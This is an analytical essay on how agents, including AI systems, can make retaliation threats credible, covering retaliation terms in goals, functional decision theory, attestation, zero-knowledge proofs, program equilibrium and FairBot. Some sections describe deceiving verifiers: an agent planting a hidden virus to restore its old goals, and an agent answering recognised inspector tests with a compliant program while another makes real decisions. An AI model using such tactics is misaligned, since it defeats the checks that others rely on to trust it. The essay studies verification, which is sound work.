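One could still object that rationality involves more than serving whatever goals one has. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes the possibility that senseless, destructive revenge can't be among the ends of a truly rational agent. On that view, adopting the retaliation term would be just another way of becoming irrational. But Other doesn't need to settle this question, because he only needs to know that Self will punish, and the term ensures that Self will.

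Judged by its old goals, Self still loses something by retaliating. In the example, it gives up 1 whenever Other betrays it by accident, an average of 0.05 per game. A Self that could bluff perfectly would get 0.90 instead of 0.85. But if Other saw through the bluff, he would betray Self and leave it with −1. So Self does better by its old goals with the retaliation term unless a bluff would work more than about 97% of the time.

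### Following the best policy without changing one's goals

Perhaps Self could keep its old goals and punish anyway because punishing is part of its best policy. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on the plan that is best overall and then carries out every step, including steps it would not choose if it were deciding afresh at that point. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's answers to the toxin puzzle and questions the lessons Kavka drew from it.

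Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning. An agent that follows this theory looks for the best output of its decision procedure, taking into account that other agents may be predicting that output. If Other decides whether to betray Self by working out what Self's procedure would do, then the procedure's response to betrayal affects Other's choice as well as Self's. Self gets 0.85 on average if its procedure punishes betrayal and 0 if it forgives. The agent therefore punishes, even after an accident, and would presumably drink the toxin for the same sort of reason.

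This gives a different answer to Miller and colleagues' puzzle. In the trust game, Other cares what Self wants only as evidence of what Self will do. If Self can be relied on to punish while keeping its old goals, it doesn't need new ones. But the villain with the scanner demands a change in the goals themselves, and no policy can substitute for that change. Miller and colleagues note that the choice of decision theory probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they do not pursue the question.

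A policy has some advantages over a retaliation term. Self does not have to work out in advance how much revenge should be worth, and it will never come to welcome being wronged. A policy can also avoid some pointless punishments. Suppose Self finds out after a betrayal that Other could not have known anything about how Self makes decisions. The retaliation term would still make Self punish him, but an agent following its best policy would let the betrayal pass, since its response could not have influenced him. However, if the agent spared everyone who knew nothing about it, people could betray it safely by choosing not to find out how it makes decisions. Its best policy may therefore be to punish anyone who could have found out and chose not to.

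The philosophical dispute remains. A betrayed Self that follows its best policy knowingly takes −2 when it could have −1, judged by its unchanged goals. The defence is the same as Gauthier's, that one should judge the whole policy, so the objections of Vorobej and Lewis apply here too. With a retaliation term, Self never has to act against its current goals. Without such a term or some other commitment, an agent that always does what is best from the present moment on will not punish. Friedman and Singh's players reason this way.

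Following a policy also doesn't make a threat easier to believe, because announcing a policy proves no more than announcing a desire for revenge. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour make the related argument that Gauthier's theory makes sense only if prior commitments ensure that the retaliator will carry out its threats. An agent with a retaliation term must show others what it wants and that it acts on those wants, whereas an agent without one must show them how it makes decisions and that it will still make them that way after a betrayal, when its own goals favour not retaliating.

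## Proving that the term is there

An agent that only pretended to have a retaliation term would do slightly better than one that really had it. In the running example, where Other betrays by accident 5% of the time, Self averages 0.85 with the term but would average 0.90 with a perfect bluff. Other knows this, so he has to establish four things before he relies on what Self shows him:

1. The goals Self shows him include the term, and the term is strong enough to deter him.
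2. Those goals govern the system that will respond to a betrayal.
3. Nothing hidden can override them.
4. They will still be in force after he has betrayed Self.

### Reading the goals

Self could show Other its program. If the program contains Self's goals as a formula, such as U = y + v ln h, Other only has to find v and check that it is greater than c.

An arbitrary program may be much harder to read, and no method can work out how every possible program will respond to betrayal. For any proposed checker, one can write a program that, when betrayed, runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker then either gives a wrong answer about this program or never finishes. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every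 question about what programs compute.

This limit applies only to methods that must work for all programs. Self wants to be understood, so it can choose a form that is easy for Other to check. Suppose a separate routine decides how Self responds, its only input is whether Other cooperated or betrayed, and it must answer within a million steps. Other can run the routine on "betrayed" and see the response. The contrary program can't exist in this form, because running the checker on itself would use up its million steps before it could do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

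But such a simple routine can't take much into account. For example, it couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate betrayal. Miller and colleagues still expect that many agents would rewrite themselves to make their goals easier to see, and might converge on kinds of utility functions that others can easily verify. An agent that could simplify its program but kept it obscure would then look suspicious.

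### Proving the term without showing everything

Showing the whole program may also reveal things Self would rather hide, such as the highest price it would pay for something. Miller and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could submit to an evaluator, a program that reads their code and reveals their utility functions but nothing else.

The agents would have to trust the evaluator to be accurate and to keep their secrets. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, but the lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that much.

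Canetti and colleagues show how to replace a go-between with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. They focus mainly on sellers who want to keep the rules of a sale secret. The seller first sends a cryptographic commitment, roughly an encrypted copy of the rules that the seller can't change afterwards, and a proof that the rules have certain properties. Later the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from those rules.

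In their simplest example, the seller hides a price. The seller writes it in binary and replaces each 0 with a random power of g and each 1 with a random power of h, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose the prime is only 7, g is 2 and h is 4. A 0 might become 2¹, which is 2, and a 1 might become 4², which is 16 and leaves a remainder of 2. A buyer who sees a 2 therefore can't tell which digit it hides. With a prime this small, the seller could find both powers and later claim either digit, but with an enormous prime, a seller who has made the number from g has no practical way to find the matching power of h.

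The same techniques can prove that one hidden number is greater than another. Self could in principle prove that its v is above 0.5, the value of c in the earlier example, without revealing v. Other would learn that it wouldn't gain by betraying Self, but not how much Self would sacrifice to avenge a betrayal. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe, that Self doesn't have extraordinary computing power, and that it doesn't make an extremely lucky guess. As Canetti and colleagues point out, secure web browsing depends on the same kind of assumptions.

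However, a zero-knowledge proof establishes only the exact statement being proved. Canetti and colleagues note that economists largely agree on what a buyer needs to know about the rules of a sale, but that in many possible applications it is unclear what should be proved. A statement about a retaliation term would have to define betrayal, because proving that v is above 0.5 is no use if Self's program doesn't count what Other is planning as a betrayal.

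The proof also doesn't force Self to act on the goals it has committed to. If a seller breaks the hidden rules, the buyer can detect it, and Canetti and colleagues assume that the seller can then be punished. But Self's threat has to work even if nobody will punish Self for failing to carry it out.

### Checking which program is running

Other therefore needs evidence that the program he has examined is the one that will act. Some processors can provide it through a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how such hardware attests to what it is running by measuring the software loaded at launch and signing the result in a way that others can trace to the manufacturer. Other could compare this measurement with one taken from the program he examined. He would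 then have to trust the manufacturer, but not Self.

However, Self may own the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that these environments are not designed to withstand a physical attacker, and mentions an attack that taps the connection between processor and memory. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to properties of large generative models, excludes physical attacks from the threats it considers. Other should therefore put little weight on attestation unless the machine is somewhere Self can't tamper with it.

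Customers of AI companies already face a similar problem, since someone who pays for one language model may secretly get a cheaper one. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, review 50 defences for such services, including several ways to check which model is running:

- Hardware isolation with attestation slows most queries by less than 7% on one recent type of chip.
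- A system called zkLLM can prove in zero knowledge that a model with up to 13 billion parameters produced a given answer, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes.
- A customer can compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. One such test uses about ten samples per prompt and typically detects a distortion 77% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues find that customers can't use any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against a dishonest provider unless the provider cooperates. This is a serious obstacle in business, but it matters less for a retaliation term, because an agent that has the term wants to prove it.

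These methods also prove only part of what Other needs to know. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, explain that a zero-knowledge proof ties an answer to whatever private weights the provider committed to, not to an independently known model. Even if Other knew which network was running, he would still have to find out what its goals were.

### Trained networks and hidden parts

A trained neural network's goals are not written down as a formula. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and Other can't look through them for v. Asking the network may not help either. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that an agent's model of itself may not match what it ends up doing, so even an honest answer could be wrong.

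Other could stage some betrayals and see whether the network retaliates, but the network might behave differently in situations he didn't think to test. Similar tests have a discouraging record. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Nasr and others of twelve defences meant to keep language models from following harmful or planted instructions. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

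Self might also recognise the tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to identify language models from their answers, considers providers that spot known test questions and send them to the genuine model, but send all other questions to a cheaper one. Self could likewise use a program that retaliates to answer the inspectors, and leave the real decisions to one that doesn't.

A line of code, a hardware switch or a private instruction to a delegate could also cancel the punishment. Reading the whole program would reveal the line of code but not the switch or the instruction. Even a perfect proof that one machine has the term doesn't rule out a second machine that can override it. Other would have to know that the machine he examined controls the means of punishment and that nothing else does.

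This would be easiest if the means of punishment were controlled by a small, separate device that Other could inspect completely. But Self would then be handing the decision to the device, as with the time lock on the bank vault, and would no longer need to change its own goals.

### Whether the term will last

Other also needs to know what Self will want after he betrays it. Attestation at launch doesn't settle this if the program can change while it runs, and he could check again only after betraying Self.

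Miller and colleagues describe how an agent might cheat. Before it changes its goals, it hides a virus near its code to restore the old ones later. The virus has to work against the agent's will, because by then the agent wants to keep its new goals. In the trust game, the ideal virus would act after a betrayal but before the punishment, and would save Self 1 each time.

Self's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that the term will last. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which an agent worries that its past self planted such a virus and then gave it false memories to hide the fact. This agent could honestly deny that it will ever revert, and even a perfect lie detector would not expose the plan. But the agent does have a good reason to search for the virus. Miller and colleagues expect agents that change their goals to take such precautions, which make changing goals take more effort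 and so less attractive.

Self could instead store the term where nothing can alter it. This would reassure Other, but Self could no longer adjust the term if circumstances changed. Suppose the term makes Self inflict a harm of exactly 2, and betrayal later becomes worth 3.5 to Other instead of 2. He would then get 1.5 by betraying Self and only 1 by cooperating, so the term would no longer deter him. Self might do better with a lock that let it strengthen the term but never weaken it.

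An agent's power to rewrite its goals also makes its reputation a weaker substitute for proof that those goals will last. Suppose an ordinary agent expects to play ten more games with people who have heard how it behaved. If letting one betrayal pass meant that nobody would fear it again, it would save 1 now but lose 0.85 in each of those games, or 8.5 in total, so it would punish. An agent that could install a new term and prove it before the next game could let the betrayal pass and lose only the resources needed to prove it. Its past behaviour also reveals less about what it wants now. Miller and colleagues add that others could still partly predict its goals, because it changes them to influence how others treat it.

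### How much doubt a threat can survive

No method gives complete certainty, so it matters whether a little doubt would make the term useless. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that it would, because the advantage of committing first disappears if there is even a slight chance that the other side will misread the commitment.

The trust game shows why. Suppose Self secretly decides whether to adopt the term. Other then examines Self with a misperception rate m of 1%, meaning that he misses a real term 1% of the time and sees a term that isn't there 1% of the time. If Self trusts him, their average material payoffs, including the 5% of accidents, are as follows.

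| | Other means to cooperate | Other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Self has the term | Self 0.85, Other 0.95 | Self −2, Other 0 |
| Self doesn't have it | Self 0.90, Other 1.05 | Self −1, Other 2 |

Self can also opt out, which gives both of them 0.

Suppose Other is sure that Self has adopted the term. If he doesn't see one, he will conclude that he has misread Self and cooperate anyway. But then Self could get 0.90 instead of 0.85 by leaving out the term, so Other would be wrong to be sure. Now suppose Other is sure that Self has not adopted the term. If he sees one, he will put this down to error and betray, so Self opts out. Self opting out is the only outcome that can be an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that neither player chooses at random. This holds however small m is, as long as it isn't zero. The argument requires that the term lower Self's payoff even when it works, as it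 does here because of the accidents. Without accidents, Self would gain nothing by leaving it out.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The example also has an equilibrium in which Self adopts the term 99% of the time and always trusts Other. Other cooperates whenever he sees the term and betrays about 2.7% of the time when he doesn't.

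Neither player can gain by changing strategy. When Other sees no term, he may have missed a real one (0.99 × 0.01) or Self may lack it (0.01 × 0.99), and the two are equally likely. Cooperating would bring him 0.95 more than betraying in the first case and 0.95 less in the second, so he is indifferent. Self is indifferent too, because without the term it would lose less to accidents but exactly that much more to betrayals. Self gets about 0.849 on average, almost as much as with perfect visibility. Even if Other misread Self 10% of the time, Self would still get 0.84.

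Bagwell's own example has a similar equilibrium. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculates that it exists as long as the second player reads the first player's move correctly at least three-quarters of the time.

Experiments support van Damme and Hurkens. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), 120 economics students played a game much like Bagwell's for five rounds, with a new partner each time. The first player chose whether to commit to an aggressive move, and the second saw a signal that was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. With 1% errors, the number of first players who committed rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% errors, it rose from 7 to 14. With a perfect signal, it stayed at about 15, perhaps because the students got bored. In the last round of each noisy version, 19 of the 20 second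 players acted on the signal they saw.

If Other believes what he sees in this way, Bagwell's problem doesn't arise, because Other would almost always betray Self if Self left out the term. But the students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a signal would be wrong, so they knew that nobody was trying to fool them, while Other can't assume that Self isn't trying to fool him.

A good proof could also avoid the problem by making bad news reliable. In Bagwell's argument, Other ignores bad news because it might be a mistake. But if agents with the term always pass a test, failing it proves that Self lacks the term, even if agents without it sometimes pass too. Other would then betray. Since bluffing benefits Self in this example only if it works more than about 97% of the time, a test that exposed one fake in thirty would make Self adopt the real term. The zero-knowledge proofs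 of Canetti and colleagues are one-sided in this way, because a seller whose rules have the promised properties can always pass the check.

The test should also be easy for Other to carry out. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first player's move makes commitment worthless. If Other were sure that Self had the term, he would have no reason to bear the cost of checking, and Self could then leave it out. The result doesn't hold when players are less than perfectly rational, and *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the second player can choose how precise a signal to buy. Still, Self would be wise to bear the cost of the proof.

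### Goals that nobody can see

If Other can't examine Self at all, he has to work out what goals Self would have reason to adopt. Katz studied this problem for secret contracts between owners and managers in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991). If owner and manager want the same things and an ordinary contract would solve any problems between them, a secret contract has no strategic effect. A rival who can't see the contract won't react to a change in it, so the owner might as well tell the manager to maximise profit, and the rival will expect this.

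Katz also found an exception. Most real contracts have to address problems inside the firm, such as motivating a manager or sharing risk with him. Terms written for these purposes can change how the manager treats rivals, and the rivals can predict this without seeing the contract. For example, a firm that can't watch its salesmen may pay them by the sale, so competitors can expect them to fight hard for customers. Similarly, Other might believe that Self has a desire for revenge, even though he can't see it, if he knew that Self had some independent reason to have it, but he would need proof of a term adopted purely to deter him.

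### What silence reveals

Once agents can prove their goals, an agent's failure to do so is evidence about those goals. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that everyone knows would force you to tell the truth. If you could cast it before a first date or a criminal trial and chose not to, people would trust you less than if no such spell existed. Similarly, if Self can easily prove its goals but doesn't, Other will assume that Self has no retaliation term.

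This does little harm if Self can adopt the term and prove it. It is worse if the truth is bad and Self can't change it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the agent will find out which. The attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong and destroys it if he knows it is weak. If he isn't sure, he raids the surrounding fields, which does much less damage than destroying the castle.

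If everyone knows the agent can lie, the attacker will ignore whatever it says and raid the fields every time. Now suppose everyone knows that the agent has changed its goals so that it never lies. The agent will say so when the castle is strong, so the attacker will take silence to mean that the castle is weak. The agent therefore can't protect a weak castle by saying nothing. Half of the time the castle is strong and the attacker leaves, and the other half it is weak and he destroys it.

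Let D be the loss if the castle is destroyed and R the loss from a raid. An agent that can't lie loses D/2 on average, while one that can lie always loses R, so being unable to lie is a disadvantage if R is less than D/2. For example, if D is 100 and R is 20, the agent that can't lie loses 50 on average and the other loses 20. If R is 60, the agent that can't lie does better on average.

Silence reveals less if an agent with good news might be unable to share it. If half of the messages from agents with strong castles were lost, a silent agent's castle would be weak only two-thirds of the time, and the attacker might still prefer to raid. The agent could also bind itself never to discuss the castle. It would have to do this before learning whether the castle was strong or weak, and convince the attacker that it had done so. Silence would then reveal nothing, and the agent would lose only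 R even if it could not lie.

The same reasoning limits what a zero-knowledge proof can hide. If Self proves only that v is above 0.5, Other learns nothing more from the proof itself. But if Other knows that Self would have gained by proving a higher figure, and could easily have done so if it were true, he can infer that Self's v isn't much higher than 0.5.

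## Program equilibrium: commitment by showing one's source code

If an agent shows others the program that will choose its actions, they may be able to predict those actions without knowing what the agent wants. Game theorists have worked out what could happen if both sides did this. Their usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has decided. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Self's listed first:

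| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Self defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Self gets 1 more by defecting whatever Other does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if Other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Other defects. The same is true of Other, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

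In the trust game, Self could punish Other after a betrayal. The Prisoner's Dilemma ends once both players have chosen simultaneously, so any punishment would have to take effect within that single choice.

### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, makes this possible by having each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it selects an action. In his example, two programmers decide whether to let the public use their disk space, and each would most like to refuse while the other allows it. Tennenholtz relies on John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

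*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a current version of the definition. Let run(P, Q) be the action that program P selects when it reads program Q. Every allowed program must eventually stop and select an action, whatever it reads. If Self submits P and Other submits Q, Self plays run(P, Q) and Other plays run(Q, P). They then get the original game's payoffs for those actions, written S(P, Q) for Self and O(P, Q) for Other.

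A pair of programs (P\*, Q\*) is a program equilibrium if

S(P\*, Q\*) ≥ S(P, Q\*) for every allowed P, and

O(P\*, Q\*) ≥ O(P\*, Q) for every allowed Q.

In other words, neither player would gain by submitting a different program. This is simply a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

The allowed programs include one that ignores what it reads and always defects. If both players submit it, neither gains by switching, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But Tennenholtz found that the following program gives a better one:

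*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Call this program M. The proof that two copies of M form an equilibrium is short:

1. If both players submit M, the texts match. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
2. If Other submits any other program, the texts don't match, so Self's copy of M defects.
3. Since Self defects, Other gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so he can't gain by switching.
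4. The game is symmetric, so Self can't gain by switching either.

The usual argument for defecting compares Other's payoffs while holding Self's action fixed. That is correct in the original game, but in the program game Other can't replace M without also changing what Self's program does. He would still like to defect while Self cooperates, but no program he could submit would achieve this.

### How a program recognises its own text

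M has to compare the other program's text with its own. It can't contain a complete copy of its own text, because it would then have to be longer than itself. Tennenholtz therefore gives his programming language a built-in term that refers to the program's own text.

Howard shows that a program written in an ordinary language can recognise a copy of itself. His program consists of some instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. If the instructions are 300 characters long, the whole program has 602 characters, including the two quotation marks. Any text that passes the check must be the same 300 characters followed by a quoted copy of them, so it must be identical to the whole program. The program can therefore recognise all 602 characters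 using a quoted passage of only 300. Howard also gives a 37-line version in BASIC.

Howard credits the game theorist Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players who have complete descriptions of themselves written on their foreheads. Just before Howard's article was printed, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. The economist Ariel Rubinstein explained the result again in a 1998 book on bounded rationality and pointed out that it extends to other games. Tennenholtz then named the idea "program equilibrium" and proved a general theorem about it.

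Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of M and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of M gets 2 from each of its four games against other copies and 1 from each of the remaining five, for a total of 13.

The programs could differ in everything except the part that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compare only that part. This is Howard's reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so have no dilemma to solve. One could even write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

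### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other side can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this value is 1 for each player, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 1 by defecting too.

Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax value and that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary. No program equilibrium of a two-player game gives a player less than its minmax value, because the player could always secure that much with a program that ignored the other program's text.

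Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was well known before anyone published it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) explain in *Program equilibrium* that players who meet repeatedly can punish a deviation in later rounds. In a program game, the punishment can come in the same round, because each program reads the other before it acts.

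To support a particular bargain, both players submit a program with the following instructions:

*If the other program's text is the same as mine, play my part of the bargain. Otherwise, hold the other player to its minmax value.*

The program's text lists both parts of the bargain, and each copy can identify which player it is acting for, so the two copies can behave differently even though their texts are identical.

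Now suppose the bargain requires Other always to cooperate, but Self to cooperate only with probability x. When Self cooperates, both get 2, and when Self defects, Self gets 3 and Other gets 0. On average, Self gets 2x + 3(1 − x), or 3 − x, and Other gets 2x.

| x | Self's average | Other's average | Can it be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
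| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes, just |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | No |

At x = 0.6, Other gets 1.2. If he submits any different program, Self's program will defect and he will get at most 1. He therefore does best to accept the bargain, even though Self takes 1.4 of the 1.6 that the two gain over mutual defection. The theorem equally supports this bargain, the fair one at x = 1, and bargains in which Other exploits Self in the same way. It doesn't determine which one the players will choose.

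How far one player can exploit the other depends on how badly each can hurt the other. Suppose we add a third action, attack, which leaves both players with −10 no matter what the other does. Each player's minmax value then falls from 1 to −10. Self can now submit a program under which Self always defects and Other always cooperates if the two programs' texts match, and Self attacks if they don't. Other gets 0 if he submits the same program and −10 if he doesn't. An attack would hurt Self as much as Other, but Self can't reconsider, because its program has already fixed the response.

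### What commitment devices change

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) generalises the idea beyond computer programs. A commitment device can be anything that selects a player's action in response to the other player's device, such as a lawyer, an advertisement or a contract. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The underlying game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for either spouse than the alternatives, and if both hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

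A commitment device has to respond to the other device, not to the action the other device selects, because otherwise there may be no consistent outcome. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than whatever the other charges, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The problem disappears if each shop must print a price in its advertisement and can respond only to the price printed in the other's. If the shops print $500 and $480 and each promises to undercut the other's printed price by $50, they will charge $430 and $450 respectively.

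Kalai and colleagues also make commitment voluntary. A player can choose an action in the original game without committing. The other player's device can't react to which action it is, but it reacts to the refusal to commit with a minmax punishment.

Their theorem covers more bargains than Tennenholtz's because the players can coordinate their random choices. Suppose two players want the same prize. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. With independent random choices, the best equal bargain has each player fighting five-eighths of the time. Each then averages only 3.125, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does. If they could instead pick one of them at random to fight, each would average 5. Kalai and colleagues report the same two averages for a slightly more complicated game.

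The players can make a joint random choice without an outside referee. Each player puts a random number between 0 and 1 into its device. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. In the prize game, the devices could have Self fight alone if the result is below 0.5 and Other fight alone otherwise. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so Self gets the prize. Neither player can improve its chances by picking a particular number, because the result is random as long as the other player's number is random. The loser would rather fight and get 2 than give way and get 0, so the devices must still bind the players after the draw.

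*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes the two approaches by where randomisation occurs. Tennenholtz lets programs make random choices while they run, whereas Kalai and colleagues have players choose at random among deterministic devices.

Devices can also pass on information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be at Self's home, at Other's home or at a third place. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without communication, they can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. With devices, they can succeed every time. A player with the treasure at home chooses a device that always stays there. A player without it chooses one that goes to the other's home if the other's device stays there, and to the third place otherwise.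 *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the general result to games in which players have private information.

### Programs compared with retaliation terms

A program such as M determines what a player will do, so it can punish without having punishment as a goal. A retaliation term gives an agent the goal of retaliating and leaves the agent to work out how.

If both players submit programs, they may not need revenge. In the trust game, both could submit the same program. When playing as Self, it trusts Other if their texts match and opts out if they don't. When playing as Other, it cooperates if the texts match and betrays if they don't. Other would then lose by submitting a program that betrays, because Self would opt out. If Other's program still betrays by accident 5% of the time, Self can leave these accidents unpunished and average 0.90, rather than the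 0.85 it would average by punishing them. But this arrangement requires Other to show his program and be bound by it. A retaliation term can deter someone who has shown Self nothing, such as a human opponent, as long as he can see what Self wants.

A text match is also much easier to verify than a retaliation term. Other's program only has to compare two files character by character, and Other doesn't have to examine Self's goals. Each player still has to understand its own program, or it won't know what it is agreeing to.

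Both methods assume that each player runs the program it shows. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this by running the same files it compares. Agents that run their programs on their own machines would need something like attestation. Tennenholtz notes that even a shared computer that works out the actions may not be the authority that carries them out. In that case, a player whose program selected "cooperate" might still defect. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and point out that people can often query an AI model without seeing the numbers that determine its behaviour.

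A retaliation term has an advantage in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose Self's program responds to betrayal by cutting off deliveries, and Other finds another supplier before betraying Self. The program would still cut off deliveries, but this would no longer hurt Other. An agent with a retaliation term would look for another way to hurt him. That would make the term harder for Other to evade, but it would also make Self's exact response harder to predict. Kalai and colleagues leave open what players can achieve with devices that only restrict their later choices, and a retaliation term is probably closer to such a partial commitment than to a complete program.

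M responds to the other program's text, so it doesn't punish a program that is written to cooperate but defects by accident, as a retaliation term normally would. If each player's program defects by accident 5% of the time, both players still get an average payoff of 1.95. But if a copying error changes one character in one player's copy of M, both programs will defect, although neither player tried to cheat. Tennenholtz assumes that anyone who submits a program too faulty to run gets a very low payoff, but this doesn't help with a copy that runs but no longer matches.

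In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, such an error reduces each player's payoff from 2 to 1. In the version with attacks, it could leave both with −10. By comparison, an agent with the logarithmic retaliation term at v = 0.6 gives up only 0.6 when it punishes an accident. A text-matching program with a minmax punishment therefore fails worse, unless the retaliation term is linear and uncapped, in which case the agent might sacrifice everything it has. The players could limit the damage by choosing a milder punishment. For example, their programs can support the fair bargain by defecting when the texts differ, without attacking.

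### When the texts differ by a space

Howard points out that adding a few spaces to his program, and changing the stored copy to match, produces another program that recognises itself. Each version will cooperate with its own copies but defect against the other. If five players in his tournament used one version and five used the other, each would get 13 instead of the 18 they would get if all ten used the same one. Howard remarks that hostility between groups with only minute differences also occurs in the real world.

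The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Kalai and colleagues describe a property office with many possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think the two would be unlikely to choose the same contract without talking first. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games of this kind and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies among them. Programs that two such models wrote independently would almost never match character for character, even if both programs were meant to cooperate.

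A program could ignore spaces when it compared texts, but it would still treat a copy with a renamed variable as different. Checking whether the other program behaves the same way would be more useful, but van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general method can decide this for every pair of programs. A less demanding approach is to try to prove, or find out by simulation, that the other program will cooperate.

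## Programs that cooperate without being identical

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace M's comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. They call their program FairBot:

*If I can prove that the other program will cooperate with me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs if each program is coded as a number.

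FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because there is a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no such proof exists.

Whether two FairBots will cooperate is harder to predict, because each will do so only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty a version of this question and gave them five minutes to discuss it. About 95% thought the proof searches would fail and the programs would defect.

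### Why two FairBots cooperate

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves the statement φ", and □φ for the statement, within PA, that φ has a proof. Löb's theorem is then

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable in PA, then PA can prove the statement itself. So unless PA can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, it can't even prove that the hypothesis is true if provable. This is surprising because it seems obvious that anything provable is true.

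Barasz and colleagues credit the result about FairBot to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement that Self's FairBot cooperates and B the statement that Other's does. PA can prove each of the following steps:

1. If B has a proof, Self's FairBot cooperates, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has one and B has one.
3. By steps 1 and 2, if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.

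Step 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as φ. PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem, which Critch and colleagues outline for this case, explains how the programs avoid waiting for each other forever. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ has a proof, then C." Logicians can construct self-referential sentences like Ψ.

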